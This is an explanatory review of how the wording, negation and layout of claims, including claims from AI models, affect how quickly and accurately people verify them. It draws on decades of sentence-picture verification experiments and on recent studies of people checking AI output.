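# How the format of an AI claim changes how well humans can verify it

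## What it takes to check a claim, and how checking is measured

Verifying a claim means comparing it with evidence and judging it true or false. Psychologists have timed people doing this since at least the 1960s, often with short sentences and simple drawings. This research has a new use now that many of the claims people read come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluently whether or not what they write is true.

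A model can state the same fact in many ways. It can write that most clinics reopened, or that fewer than half stayed shut. It can put the claim in the middle of a paragraph or on its own line, with or without the source's page number. These choices do not affect whether the claim is true, but they can change how long a person takes to check it and how often the person judges it correctly.

### From claim to verdict

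Suppose a tenant gives a language model a 30-page lease and asks about subletting a room. The model answers, "The lease does not allow subletting." But clause 14 reads, "The tenant may underlet the premises with the landlord's written consent." The model's claim is false, and the tenant, starting from the answer, has to work that out.

The tenant first reads the claim and works out what would make it true, then searches 30 pages for the evidence. After finding clause 14, the tenant still has to put the claim and the clause into comparable form, which here means recognising that "underlet" is a lawyer's word for "sublet" and that permission with a condition attached is still permission. The tenant can then compare the two, see that they conflict, and answer "false".

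Layout matters most when the reader is searching for evidence. A link to clause 14, or the clause printed beside the answer, removes nearly all of the searching. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people fail to notice relevant evidence. Layout can also help with reading, by separating one claim from the next, and with comparing, by showing the claim and evidence together so that the reader doesn't have to remember either.

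Wording also affects whether a search finds the source passage. A tenant who types "sublet" into the search box of this lease will find nothing. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed academic researchers having the same problem. One copied the phrase "mind perception theory" from a ChatGPT answer, searched for it in the source paper and got no results; the search worked only without the word "theory". Other participants' searches failed because the model had rephrased the source, or because they could not remember its exact words. Page numbers would have helped, but the models only occasionally gave a precise location.

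Wording probably has its largest effects in the middle of the process, where the reader puts the claim and the evidence into the same form and compares them. In 1972 the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase proposed that people turn a sentence and a picture into the same abstract code and compare the codes piece by piece. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* that, in this model, each mismatch flips a provisional answer between true and false, and each flip takes time. On this account, a "not" in the claim adds work even for a reader who fully understands it.

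### Checking model output in 2026

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 researchers, from doctoral students to postdocs, who used language models for half an hour on tasks from their own work. The participants thought aloud while working and were interviewed afterward. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

Participants left much of the output unchecked. Six put off verification until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise. Six noticed inaccuracies but accepted the answer anyway. One of them saw that the model had written "GPT-4" for "GPT-4V" and decided that the two were equivalent. Another participant checked one quotation, found it in the source, and accepted the next two without checking them.

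The form of an answer influenced these decisions, though not always helpfully. Two participants checked the literature when they saw bold statements without a reference. References in a neat academic format reassured one person and made another suspicious. Many answers opened by paraphrasing the user's question, which led participants to believe that the rest was relevant, but some of the listed sources did not support what the answer implied. The sample is small, and thinking aloud captures only the decisions that people put into words. Most quick decisions not to check would have gone unspoken, so the true share of unchecked claims may well be higher.

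Checking also gets harder as the models get better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The strongest agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars. Graders had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. When a model's answer disagrees with the reference solution, a reader therefore has to check both, and checking the reference may require a specialist.

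### What researchers measure

The simplest way to measure checking is to time it. Reading time is how long a person spends reading the claim, and verification time runs from seeing the evidence to giving the verdict. To measure them separately, an experimenter has to show the claim before the evidence. *Verifying Negative Sentences* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1980 experiment that did this, with pictures as the evidence, and let participants read at their own pace. Some participants spent much longer than others reading the negative sentences, then judged them against the picture faster. Timing only the judgment would have made these participants look quicker than they were, because they had done part of the work while reading. When claim and evidence appear together, as in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, a single response time includes both reading and verification.

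Times should also be reported with accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, because a format that produced quick answers and many mistakes could look good if judged by time alone. Researchers commonly drop wrong verdicts before they analyse times. Wang and colleagues removed 7.6% of the trials in their main experiment because the verdicts were wrong.

Accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. If 950 of 1,000 claims are true, a person who accepts everything scores 95% but catches no errors. It is better to count rejections of false claims (hits) separately from rejections of true claims (false alarms). Some fields reverse the labels, so that accepting a true news headline counts as a hit. Counting hits and false alarms requires someone to know which claims are true. The answers that Chandra and colleagues first marked wrong and later accepted were false alarms, but nobody could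 have counted them as such until the physicists corrected their solutions.

A person can score a hit without finding the error. Suppose the model had written that the lease runs until March 2027 and does not allow subletting, and only the subletting claim was wrong. A tenant who misread the end date and rejected the answer for that reason would still score a hit. Error localization is a stricter test because the person has to point to the phrase or step that is wrong. It matters most for long answers and chains of reasoning, where a reader can't fix an error without knowing where it is.

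Trust is an attitude toward the system, which researchers usually measure with rating scales, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or acting on it. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Trust and reliance can easily differ. Nine of the 16 researchers in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues said outright that they did not trust language models, yet they used them because the models were useful.

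Ratings, behaviour and accuracy can each give a different impression of the same design. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, had 26 creative professionals edit scripts with an AI assistant that quoted from source documents. In one version, coloured underlines marked how closely each quotation matched its source. With the underlines, participants hovered over citations about 21 times on average, against 3.5 without them, and their trust ratings rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how easy it was to verify the output barely changed. The number of source documents they opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not measure the most important outcome, whether participants caught more of the wrong quotations.

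### Why rejecting more claims is not the same as judging better

A warning label, a stern tone or a long list of caveats may lead people to reject more claims, both false and true. Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the theory as a framework for studying how people detect errors in AI output.

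The theory assumes that every claim leaves the reader with some degree of doubt. False claims raise more doubt on average than true ones, but the two overlap. The reader rejects a claim when the doubt passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average doubt for false claims and the average doubt for true ones, and it follows from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

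Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d' of zero means the reader cannot tell true claims from false ones at all. The criterion c measures the threshold and equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A reader with a higher c needs more doubt before rejecting a claim. The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and they cannot be used at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the formulas to AI models' refusals and used a standard correction for such rates.

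Suppose Ana rejects 80% of the false claims she sees and 20% of the true ones, so her d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Ben rejects only 60% of the false claims but just 5% of the true ones, so his d' is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. Ben catches fewer false claims, but he is better at telling true claims from false ones. If he rejected claims more readily, until he also rejected 20% of the true ones, he would catch about 85% of the false ones, compared with Ana's 80%.

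A format that makes Ana more suspicious might lead her to reject 90% of the false claims and 34% of the true ones. Her hit rate would be ten points higher, but her sensitivity would hardly change. The table shows the results of all three cases for 1,000 claims, 100 of them false.

| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
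| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80.0% |
| Ben | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 91.5% |
| Ana, more suspicious | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 | 90 of 100 | 306 of 900 | 68.4% |

Greater suspicion can still be the right choice when a missed error could injure a patient, because catching ten more errors may justify 126 more needless rejections. But a designer could get the same result by telling people to be stricter, so the result is not evidence that the format makes claims easier to check.

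Research on misinformation ran into this problem. Several studies had found that people who played Bad News, an online game about the tricks of fake news, rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. A later reanalysis separated sensitivity from the threshold. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that in all but two cases the game had made players more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India. Everyone saw the same headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the design with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for half of them, and found no significant change in sensitivity or the threshold. A few other recent experiments have found gains in sensitivity, mostly very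 small.

Accuracy can also rise while people or machines catch fewer errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that graded answers with and without explanations. Plausible explanations made the models reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, with no clear average change in sensitivity. For one model, Google's Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose by 2 to 7 percentage points while its hit rate fell by 8 to 10. These results don't show whether people respond to explanations in the same way, but people's accuracy could also rise while their hit rate fell.

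### How far the experiments reach

The experiments on wording are precise, but they use very small tasks. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants read a question such as "Is the apple peeled?" and then saw the answer "It isn't" beside a picture of two pieces of fruit. They took about 2.7 seconds to judge a negative answer and didn't have to search for anything. *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, a critique of the early theories, argued that those theories describe at best how people check sentences they have already understood. For the tenant with the lease, understanding the clause may be most of the work of checking the claim.

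Experiments with AI output come closer to real work, but most vary the layout rather than the wording. Xu and colleagues used the same model and settings in both versions of their assistant and varied only the colours, links and source map around the text. Their results are relevant to whether the tenant would look at clause 14, but they don't show whether "The lease forbids subletting" would have been easier to check than "The lease does not allow subletting".

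## The star-and-plus experiments

Clark and Chase tested their theory with a simple picture of a star and a plus sign, one above the other. People read a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus", looked at the picture, and pressed one button for true or another for false. They didn't have to search for evidence or know anything about the subject, so if one sentence took longer to judge than another, the cause had to be its wording or how it fitted the picture.

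Each sentence named either the star or the plus first, used "is" or "isn't", and used "above" or "below", which made eight possible sentences. Pairing each sentence with each of two pictures gave 16 pairs, which fall into four types. When the star is on top, "star is above plus" is a true affirmative and "plus is above star" is a false affirmative. "Star isn't above plus" is a false negative, meaning a negative sentence that is false, and "plus isn't above star" is a true negative.

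The reader's provisional answer starts as "true" and flips at each mismatch. A false affirmative has one mismatch, in the order of the symbols, and a false negative has one in polarity (affirmative or negative). A true negative has both, so the answer flips twice and returns to "true".

Because the theory assumes these delays add up, Clark and Chase could estimate each one from differences between response times. In their first experiment, which showed sentence and picture together, the base time was 1,763 milliseconds (ms). "Below" added 93 ms, a mismatch in the order of the symbols added 187 ms, and negation added 685 ms, including any extra time needed to read "isn't". By these estimates, a reader who sees a star above a plus needs about 1.8 seconds to accept "star is above plus" and 2.7 seconds to accept "star isn't below plus", though both sentences are true of the picture.

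Researchers call the 187 ms "falsification time" because a mismatch in the order makes an affirmative sentence false. The name is confusing for negative sentences, which the same mismatch makes true.

In the abstract of their 1972 paper, reproduced by the company Psychology Software Tools, Clark and Chase wrote that their results ruled out certain other explanations, including some based on visual imagery and some in which people convert "isn't above" into "is below". Within a few years, researchers were again proposing explanations of both kinds.

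### Counting comparisons

In 1975 Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just tried to explain the same times with a single operation, repeated as often as necessary. Cheng and Huang (1980), in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*, describe how this "constituent comparison model" differs from the earlier theory. Every comparison between a part of the sentence and a part of the picture takes the same time. When the reader finds a mismatch, they mark it as dealt with and restart the series of comparisons.

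The reader compares the sentence with the picture, starting with the innermost part of the sentence, which is the symbol on top, and working outward. This part is enclosed by a marker for "affirmative", and a negative sentence has a further marker, "not", around both. The reader codes the picture as "star on top", which counts as affirmative. The table shows the comparisons in each of the four trial types for a picture with the star above the plus.

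| Trial type | Sentence | What the reader compares | Comparisons | Model's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | Star is above plus | Top symbol matches; "affirmative" matches | 2 | K |
| False affirmative | Plus is above star | Top symbol conflicts; restart; both parts pass | 1 + 2 = 3 | K + 1 |
| False negative | Star is not above plus | Top symbol and "affirmative" match, "not" conflicts; restart; all three parts pass | 3 + 3 = 6 | K + 4 |
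| True negative | Plus is not above star | Top symbol conflicts; restart; top symbol and "affirmative" pass, "not" conflicts; restart; all three parts pass | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | K + 5 |

K stands for the work a true affirmative requires, including coding the picture and pressing the button. The verdict is "true" after one or three passes through the sentence and "false" after two.

Negation takes longer than falsification in this model because "not" is the outermost part. The reader finds the conflict only at the end of a pass and then has to repeat the whole pass. A conflict over which symbol is on top appears at the first comparison, so the reader repeats only that comparison. Negation should therefore take four times as long as falsification, which is close to what Clark and Chase had found (685 ms for negation and 187 ms for falsification).

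When people see the picture before the sentence, the ratio falls to about two to one. Carpenter and Just suggested that readers then attach the "not" more narrowly, so that it replaces the affirmative marker instead of surrounding it. This would save two comparisons on every negative sentence. But according to Cheng and Huang, Catlin and Jones objected in 1976 that negation time had not fallen, and that the ratio had changed because falsification time had risen.

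Edward Shoben revised the model in 1978 to allow for this, with counts of K, K + 2, K + 4 and K + 6 when the picture comes first. The revision implies that the order of sentence and picture doesn't affect how long true affirmatives or false negatives take. But Cheng and Huang point out that Clark and Chase's second experiment had already found both to be slower when the picture came first. So the model accounted well for results when the claim came before the evidence, but had trouble when the evidence came first.

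It also could not explain why sentences with "below" take longer to verify. It gives "star is above plus" and "plus is below star" the same code, with the star on top, so both require the same number of comparisons.

### Seventy students and a straight line

Most early experiments used a few highly practised participants. MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, gave the task to 70 undergraduates at the University of Washington. Each student read a sentence for as long as needed, then pressed a key. The sentence disappeared, the picture appeared half a second later, and the student answered "true" or "false". A computer recorded reading time and verification time separately. After 32 practice trials, each student judged 128 pairs, with feedback after each answer.

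If every comparison takes the same time, the four average verification times should lie on a straight line when plotted against the model's counts. The best-fitting line starts at 749 ms and rises by 79.7 ms per comparison. It fits the averages if a true affirmative counts as one comparison, so that the four counts are 1, 2, 5 and 6. (Starting from another number would move the intercept but leave the predictions unchanged.)

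| Trial type | Measured time | Predicted time | Measured minus predicted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 773 ms | 829 ms | −56 ms | 7.0% |
| False affirmative | 972 ms | 908 ms | +64 ms | 7.9% |
| False negative | 1,195 ms | 1,148 ms | +47 ms | 9.8% |
| True negative | 1,172 ms | 1,227 ms | −55 ms | 13.2% |

The line accounts for 89.4% of the variance between trial types, compared with the 95 to 99% usually reached in earlier studies. With only four averages, an upward-sloping line will nearly always fit fairly well, so the prediction errors are more informative than the overall fit. Students gave both kinds of "true" answer about 55 ms faster than predicted and both kinds of "false" answer about 55 ms slower. True negatives, which the model predicts will be slowest, were therefore slightly faster than false negatives.

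Negation also made the students less accurate. They wrongly rejected 7.0% of true affirmative sentences and caught 92.1% of false ones, for a sensitivity (d') of about 2.9. With negative sentences, they wrongly rejected 13.2% of true ones and caught 90.2% of false ones, for a d' of about 2.4. The criterion stayed close to zero in both cases. These values are approximate because they come from the group's average error rates, but they suggest that "not" makes true and false harder to tell apart, rather than simply making readers more inclined to reject.

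Students took 628 ms longer to read negative sentences than affirmative ones (2,203 ms versus 1,575 ms). Once the picture was on the screen, negation added another 311 ms on average. About two thirds of the delay therefore came before students had any evidence to look at, and the count of comparisons does not cover that period. The critique *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension* had identified this gap two years earlier, pointing out that the models start from a code built specially for verification and do not explain how a reader arrives at it.

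"Below" had a much smaller effect than "not", adding 56 ms to reading and 58 ms to verification. Psychology Software Tools mentions the idea that people encode "below" at some level as "not above". If they do, this hidden negation adds far less time than a written one.

The effect may also vary between languages. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, ran a similar task in Hebrew, with a stick and a ball, and found no reliable delay for "below". But the condition closest to Clark and Chase's had only eight participants, and its average difference was about 50 ms, much the same as in Washington. The experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of this size. A writer who replaces "below" with "above" can expect to save the reader roughly a tenth of a second, while removing a "not" may save most of a second. Later research on frames of reference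 found other, larger difficulties with spatial words.

### Readers who picture the claim first

MacLeod and colleagues compared each student's four verification times with the model's counts, because an average over 70 people can describe a procedure that few of them used. The median correlation was 0.82, but individual correlations ranged from 0.998 down to −0.877. Some students' times were unrelated to the model's counts or even tended to fall as the counts rose.

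A clustering procedure sorted the students into 43 whom the model fitted well, 16 whom it fitted badly and 11 in between. In the well-fitted group, negation and "below" both slowed verification, and each comparison took about 121 ms. In the badly fitted group, only the verdict had a reliable effect, with "true" faster than "false". "Below" added 99 ms to verification in the well-fitted group and 7 ms in the badly fitted one.

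MacLeod and colleagues concluded that the 43 students remembered the sentence as words, described the picture to themselves in the same form and compared the two descriptions. The 16 seem to have worked out from the sentence what the picture should look like, so when it appeared they only had to see whether it matched. They had already dealt with the "not" by then, and it no longer slowed them down. Mixing these students with the others would also explain why "true" answers were faster than the line predicted.

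This explanation implies that the 16 should have spent longer reading and less time verifying, because they did some of the work while reading. They did, averaging 2,579 ms reading and 651 ms verifying, compared with 1,652 ms and 1,210 ms for the 43. MacLeod and colleagues had formed the groups from the pattern of each person's verification times, without using reading times or overall speed, so these differences are independent evidence for two strategies.

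High school test scores were consistent with this. On a test of imagining folded shapes, with a population average of 50, the picturing group averaged 60 and the group that used words averaged 49. The two groups had similar verbal scores. In the picturing group, students with better spatial scores verified faster, even after adjustment for verbal ability, while in the other group verbal scores predicted speed. The scores were at least two years old, which makes the link more convincing, but they were available for only 39 students in the two groups.

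The way the task is presented also affects which strategy people use. Tversky showed one group of students the sentence and picture together, while another group saw the sentence for five seconds, waited five more, and then saw the picture. Negation added 938 ms to the response time when the sentence and picture appeared together, but less than 20 ms after the delay. The only reliable effect in the delayed group was that students answered "true" 137 ms faster than "false". Most of the students Tversky questioned afterwards from this group said they had imagined where each figure would appear.

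The 938 ms, which includes reading time, is almost exactly the sum of the 628 ms that negation added to reading and the 311 ms it added to verification in Washington. The close agreement is partly luck, since the languages and procedures differed.

In Tversky's study, people who saw the picture after the sentence answered in 808 ms on average, compared with 2,168 ms for those who saw the two together. The 808 ms excludes the ten seconds participants had already spent reading the sentence or waiting. That delay made the final judgment faster by giving them time to prepare, so the result is not a reason to hide the evidence from someone checking an AI system's answer.

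A shorter interval may not give people enough time to picture the sentence. Carpenter and Just had shown a sentence for two seconds immediately before the picture, and MacLeod and colleagues report that response times still followed the verbal model. When students could set their own pace, only a minority took the time to picture the sentence.

### Can people switch strategies?

If the two groups used different strategies, teaching someone a strategy should produce the corresponding times. *Strategy Choice and Strategy Training in Sentence-Picture Verification* (Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod, 1980) tested this with 32 students over three days. On the first day the students did the task however they liked, and 21 produced the verbal pattern and 11 the pictorial one. On the second day the experimenters told half of the students to use words and half to form a picture, and on the third day the two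 halves swapped.

The instructions largely reproduced both patterns. With the verbal strategy, negation added 484 ms to verification, and the model's counts accounted for 98.7% of the variance between trial types. With the pictorial strategy, negation added about 50 ms, nearly all of it from six students who seem not to have adopted the strategy. Among the other 26, negation added 9 ms.

Picturing the sentence also changed when "below" slowed students down. Students who used words spent 11 ms longer reading sentences with "below" and 79 ms longer verifying them. When the same students pictured the sentence, they spent 82 ms longer reading and 10 ms longer verifying. The total extra time barely changed, but most of it now came before they saw the evidence.

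All six students who did not start using pictures scored below the median on a current spatial test. Students with weaker spatial scores also needed more practice before they got faster at verifying with pictures. But Mathews and colleagues found little sign that people choose the strategy that suits them. On the first day, six of the 16 students with high spatial scores used pictures, as did five of the 16 with low scores. The sample included only people with average verbal scores, which may have hidden a link between ability and choice. Still, the earlier finding that ability predicts choice now looks less secure than the finding that there are two strategies.

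We can also use these times to estimate when picturing a claim saves time overall. Picturing was slower for a single check: the 16 students who did it in the 1978 experiment needed 3,230 ms in total, against 2,862 ms for the 43 who used words. They spent 927 ms more on reading and 559 ms less on verification. If a reader could keep the picture in mind and check it against a second piece of evidence, the two checks would save 1,118 ms, more than the extra reading time.

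The last two columns of the table are extrapolations, because nobody in these experiments checked the same sentence twice. They are based on the assumptions that a person reads the claim only once and that each further check takes as long as the first.

| Group | Reading | Verification | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues, words (43 people) | 1,652 ms | 1,210 ms | 2,862 ms | 4,072 ms | 5,282 ms |
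| MacLeod and colleagues, pictures (16 people) | 2,579 ms | 651 ms | 3,230 ms | 3,881 ms | 4,532 ms |
| Mathews and colleagues, told to use words (32 people) | 961 ms | 1,226 ms | 2,187 ms | 3,413 ms | 4,639 ms |
| Mathews and colleagues, told to use pictures (same 32) | 2,515 ms | 559 ms | 3,074 ms | 3,633 ms | 4,192 ms |

In the 1978 data, picturing takes less total time than the verbal strategy from the second check onward. In the 1980 data, it saves time only from the third. The 1980 comparison is fairer in one respect, because the same people used both strategies and so differences in ability cannot explain the result. But the verbal instructions told students to look at the sentence just long enough to remember it, which shortened their reading time and made picturing look slower by comparison.

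The extrapolation is most relevant to someone who checks one claim against many pieces of evidence, such as an inspector who compares "the valve is not above the gauge" with 30 photographs. It is less clear what a reader would picture for a claim such as "the lease does not allow subletting". Mathews and colleagues noted that much of what university students read is hard to visualise, and suggested that this might be why most of the students preferred words.

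### What the timings cannot settle

The 16 students might have reworded the negative sentences instead of picturing them. Carpenter and Just had proposed that some people recode a negative sentence before they see the picture, turning "star is not above plus" into "plus is above star". Like picturing, recoding would lengthen reading and remove the extra time that "not" adds to verification, and a gap between sentence and picture would encourage it.

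Mathews and colleagues answered that recoding leaves affirmative sentences unchanged, so people who recode should verify them no faster than anyone else. But the students with the pictorial pattern verified them much faster. The link with spatial scores also fits picturing better than recoding. Purely verbal recoding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the group as a whole, though some individuals may well have recoded.

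The training results are weaker evidence on this question than they first appear. The pictorial instructions told students not to press the key until they had formed an image, so their reading times were bound to be longer. It is stronger evidence that negative sentences no longer took longer to verify, since nobody told the students to treat "is" and "is not" alike once the picture appeared. Mathews and colleagues also cautioned that, in the wider literature, students who know that an experimenter studies verbal reasoning may use words because they think they are supposed to.

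Cheng and Huang also questioned the verbal models. Both theories place falsification time in the comparison, after the reader has taken in the picture. If so, making the picture harder to see should slow true and false answers equally. They tested this with 30 students in Taiwan, who judged Chinese sentences such as "The figure on the right is a triangle". The figures were made of dots, shown either on a clear background or among random dots.

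False affirmatives took 199 ms longer than true ones with clear figures, and 153 ms longer with noisy figures. Cheng and Huang argue that reading "triangle" makes a triangle easier to recognise and a diamond harder, and that noise weakens this effect by forcing people to rely more on what they see. In a further experiment, people only had to name what was in a picture, and they took it in faster when it agreed with the sentence they had just read. If they are right, a reader who starts from a false claim is slower to recognise contrary evidence, even before comparing it with the claim.

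The first experiment supports this only modestly. The change from 199 to 153 ms was barely significant, and the change for negative sentences was smaller and not significant. Cheng and Huang suggested that the operations in checking a negative sentence may overlap in time, in which case subtracting one response time from another would not isolate any of them. The order effects that were a problem for Carpenter and Just's model, and the unequal falsification times in the Washington data, give some reason to take that possibility seriously.

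The delay from negation was harder to change. It was about 254 ms with clear figures and 272 ms with noisy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, Cheng and Huang compared a random mixture of all four trial types with separate blocks of affirmative and negative sentences. Falsification time fell in the blocks, but negation time changed little, and most errors involved the negation. Cheng and Huang attributed both the delay and the errors to the effort of suppressing a response. Later theories of negation developed this account in several directions.

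## Claims that say something is not so

Negative claims take longer to check than affirmative ones. People also generally confirm a true affirmative sentence faster than they reject a false one, but in the Washington experiment this difference nearly disappeared with negatives. In the earlier studies that Wang and colleagues review, true negatives sometimes took longer than false ones, false ones sometimes took longer, and sometimes the times were about equal.

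### Two ways to check a negative

Suppose the claim is "the door is not open". In the two-step procedure, the reader checks whether the door is open and then reverses the answer. In the one-step procedure, the reader works out that the door must be closed and looks for a closed door.

The two procedures predict different times. Let b be the time needed to accept a true affirmative sentence, and f the extra time needed when the evidence doesn't match what the reader is looking for. Let r be the time needed to reverse an answer, and n the time needed to work out what a negative sentence implies.

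| Trial type | Two-step procedure | One-step procedure |
|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | b | b |
| False affirmative | b + f | b + f |
| True negative | b + f + r | b + n |
| False negative | b + r | b + n + f |

If the door is closed, the claim is true, but the two-step reader looks for an open door and doesn't find one, so true negative claims take f longer than false ones. The one-step reader looks for a closed door and finds it, so for this reader false negative claims take f longer than true ones. When the claim comes before the evidence, the one-step reader can also take the extra time n while reading the claim, as the students who pictured the sentence seem to have done.

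A group of people will usually use both procedures. If they follow the two-step procedure on a share p of trials, and f is the same for both procedures, true negatives will take (2p − 1)f longer than false ones on average. At p = ½ this difference is zero, so average times can be equal even when people are checking in two different ways. Researchers therefore look for an interaction between polarity and truth, meaning that the delay for false sentences is smaller with negatives than with affirmatives. In this simplified model the two delays differ by 2pf, so any interaction suggests that people used the two-step procedure at least some of the time.

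### How the question affects the check

Wang and colleagues suspected that context determines which procedure people use. Speakers usually deny something that a listener might otherwise believe. A negative sentence on its own therefore suggests that the affirmative was plausible, which draws the reader's attention to the affirmative. A question that presupposes the negative should have the opposite effect.

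In the first test, 31 people saw a sentence, with no question, beside a picture of, say, a peeled apple and an unpeeled banana. For this picture, "the banana isn't peeled" would be true and "the apple isn't peeled" false. Negative sentences took about 25% longer than affirmative ones, and false sentences about 5% longer than true ones. These two effects did not reliably interact, which suggests that most people used the one-step procedure. But people made more mistakes on true negatives than on false ones, as the two-step procedure would predict.

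In the main experiment, 57 people read a question for a second and a half before the answer and picture appeared together. On some trials the question was "Is the banana peeled?" and the answer was "It isn't". On others the question was "Which one isn't peeled?" and the answer was "The banana". Both answers make the same claim about the same picture.

After the yes/no question, false affirmatives took about 19% longer than true ones, but true and false negatives took about the same time (2,704 ms and 2,658 ms). After the matching question, "Which one isn't peeled?", this interaction between truth and polarity disappeared, and false answers took about 10% longer than true ones whether they were affirmative or negative.

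Negatives still took about 26% longer than affirmatives after the matching question, even though people had read the word "isn't" before the picture appeared. Accuracy was 96% for affirmatives and 88% for negatives, and the type of question made no reliable difference to it. Responses were also about 9% slower overall after the matching questions. One possible reason is that readers know which fruit to look at after "Is the banana peeled?", but have to wait for the picture after "Which one isn't peeled?" The two questions therefore differ in how much they let the reader prepare, as well as in the context they set.

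Individual response times support the idea that people switch procedures. Of the 57 participants, 34 showed the two-step pattern after yes/no questions but not after matching questions, although the two kinds of trial came in random order. Another 13 showed the one-step pattern throughout, and the other 10 were harder to classify. In the experiment without questions, only 11 of the 31 participants tended toward the two-step pattern.

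If a tenant asks a chatbot a yes/no question such as "Can I sublet a room?" and it answers "The lease does not allow subletting", these results suggest that many readers would check the answer by looking for permission to sublet and then reversing what they found.

Some of the extra difficulty of negation seems to remain however people read the sentence. Vanek and Zhang (2023), in *On truth and polarity in negation processing*, had people judge equations made of shapes, such as "triangle ≠ square". The "≠" sign slowed English speakers by 343 ms and Mandarin speakers by 591 ms compared with "=", so the delay doesn't depend on the word "not". Negation may also interfere with visual processing. In *Benefiting from binary negations*, people took in about 6.8 fewer visual elements per second when they had to process a verbal negation at the same time. Repeating the negation on successive trials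 reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it.

### Does the affirmative come to mind first?

There are competing theories of how people understand a negative sentence, which is a separate question from how they check it. On one theory, understanding "the door is not open" always involves representing an open door. Clark and Chase's code had this structure, with "not" applied to an affirmative statement. In a later version, the reader imagines an open door and then shifts attention to a closed one. On the rival theory, readers directly represent what must be the case. If John is either at home or at the cinema, a listener who hears "John is not at the cinema" may simply think of him at home. Wang and colleagues favour the second theory, and argue that the affirmative comes to mind when the context makes it relevant.

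Some of the best-known evidence for the affirmative core comes from measuring the N400 with electrodes on the scalp. The N400 is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 ms after a word or picture and is larger when the item is hard to fit with what came before. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) found that false affirmatives, such as "a sparrow is a vehicle", produced a larger response than true ones. Among negatives, true sentences such as "a sparrow is not a vehicle" produced the larger response. They concluded that people process the affirmative core, here "a sparrow is a vehicle", before they deal with the "not".

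A simpler explanation is that "sparrow" and "vehicle" are unrelated words. Word associations could also explain why people are relatively quick to reject "zebras are not stripy", since "zebra" brings "stripy" to mind. Rück and colleagues removed these associations by using coloured and patterned shapes. Forty people saw, for example, a white square and a black circle, and a second later read "the circle is not white". The interaction remained. People verified true affirmatives faster than false ones, but their speeds on true and false negatives did not differ reliably. They made the most errors on true negatives.

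Rück and colleagues also varied how easily a reader could guess the last word. When two shapes differ only in colour, a sentence about one of them will probably mention colour, but the ending is harder to guess when they also differ in size. The interaction was, if anything, clearer when the ending was easy to predict, although earlier work had suggested that it arises because readers can't predict how a true negative will end. Long-term associations and poor predictability therefore can't be the whole explanation, but people may form brief associations by silently describing the shapes ("black circle, white square").

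In *Event-related Potential Correlates of Negation in a Sentence–Picture Verification Paradigm* (2008), Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues tested how long people need to take a negation into account. Sixteen German students read sentences such as "In front of the tower there is no ghost", one word at a time. Either 250 or 1,500 ms later, they saw a picture of the tower with a ghost or with something else, such as a lion.

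| Trial type | Time after 250 ms delay | Errors | Time after 1,500 ms delay | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 676 ms | 1.4% | 660 ms | 3.4% |
| False affirmative | 817 ms | 4.9% | 761 ms | 5.2% |
| True negative | 961 ms | 10.4% | 812 ms | 6.0% |
| False negative | 877 ms | 7.1% | 766 ms | 5.3% |

The longer delay reduced the average extra response time for negatives from 173 ms to 79 ms. It also brought sensitivity (d') for affirmatives and negatives closer together. Calculated from the group's error rates, d' was about 3.8 for affirmatives and 2.7 for negatives after the short delay, and 3.4 and 3.2 after the long delay.

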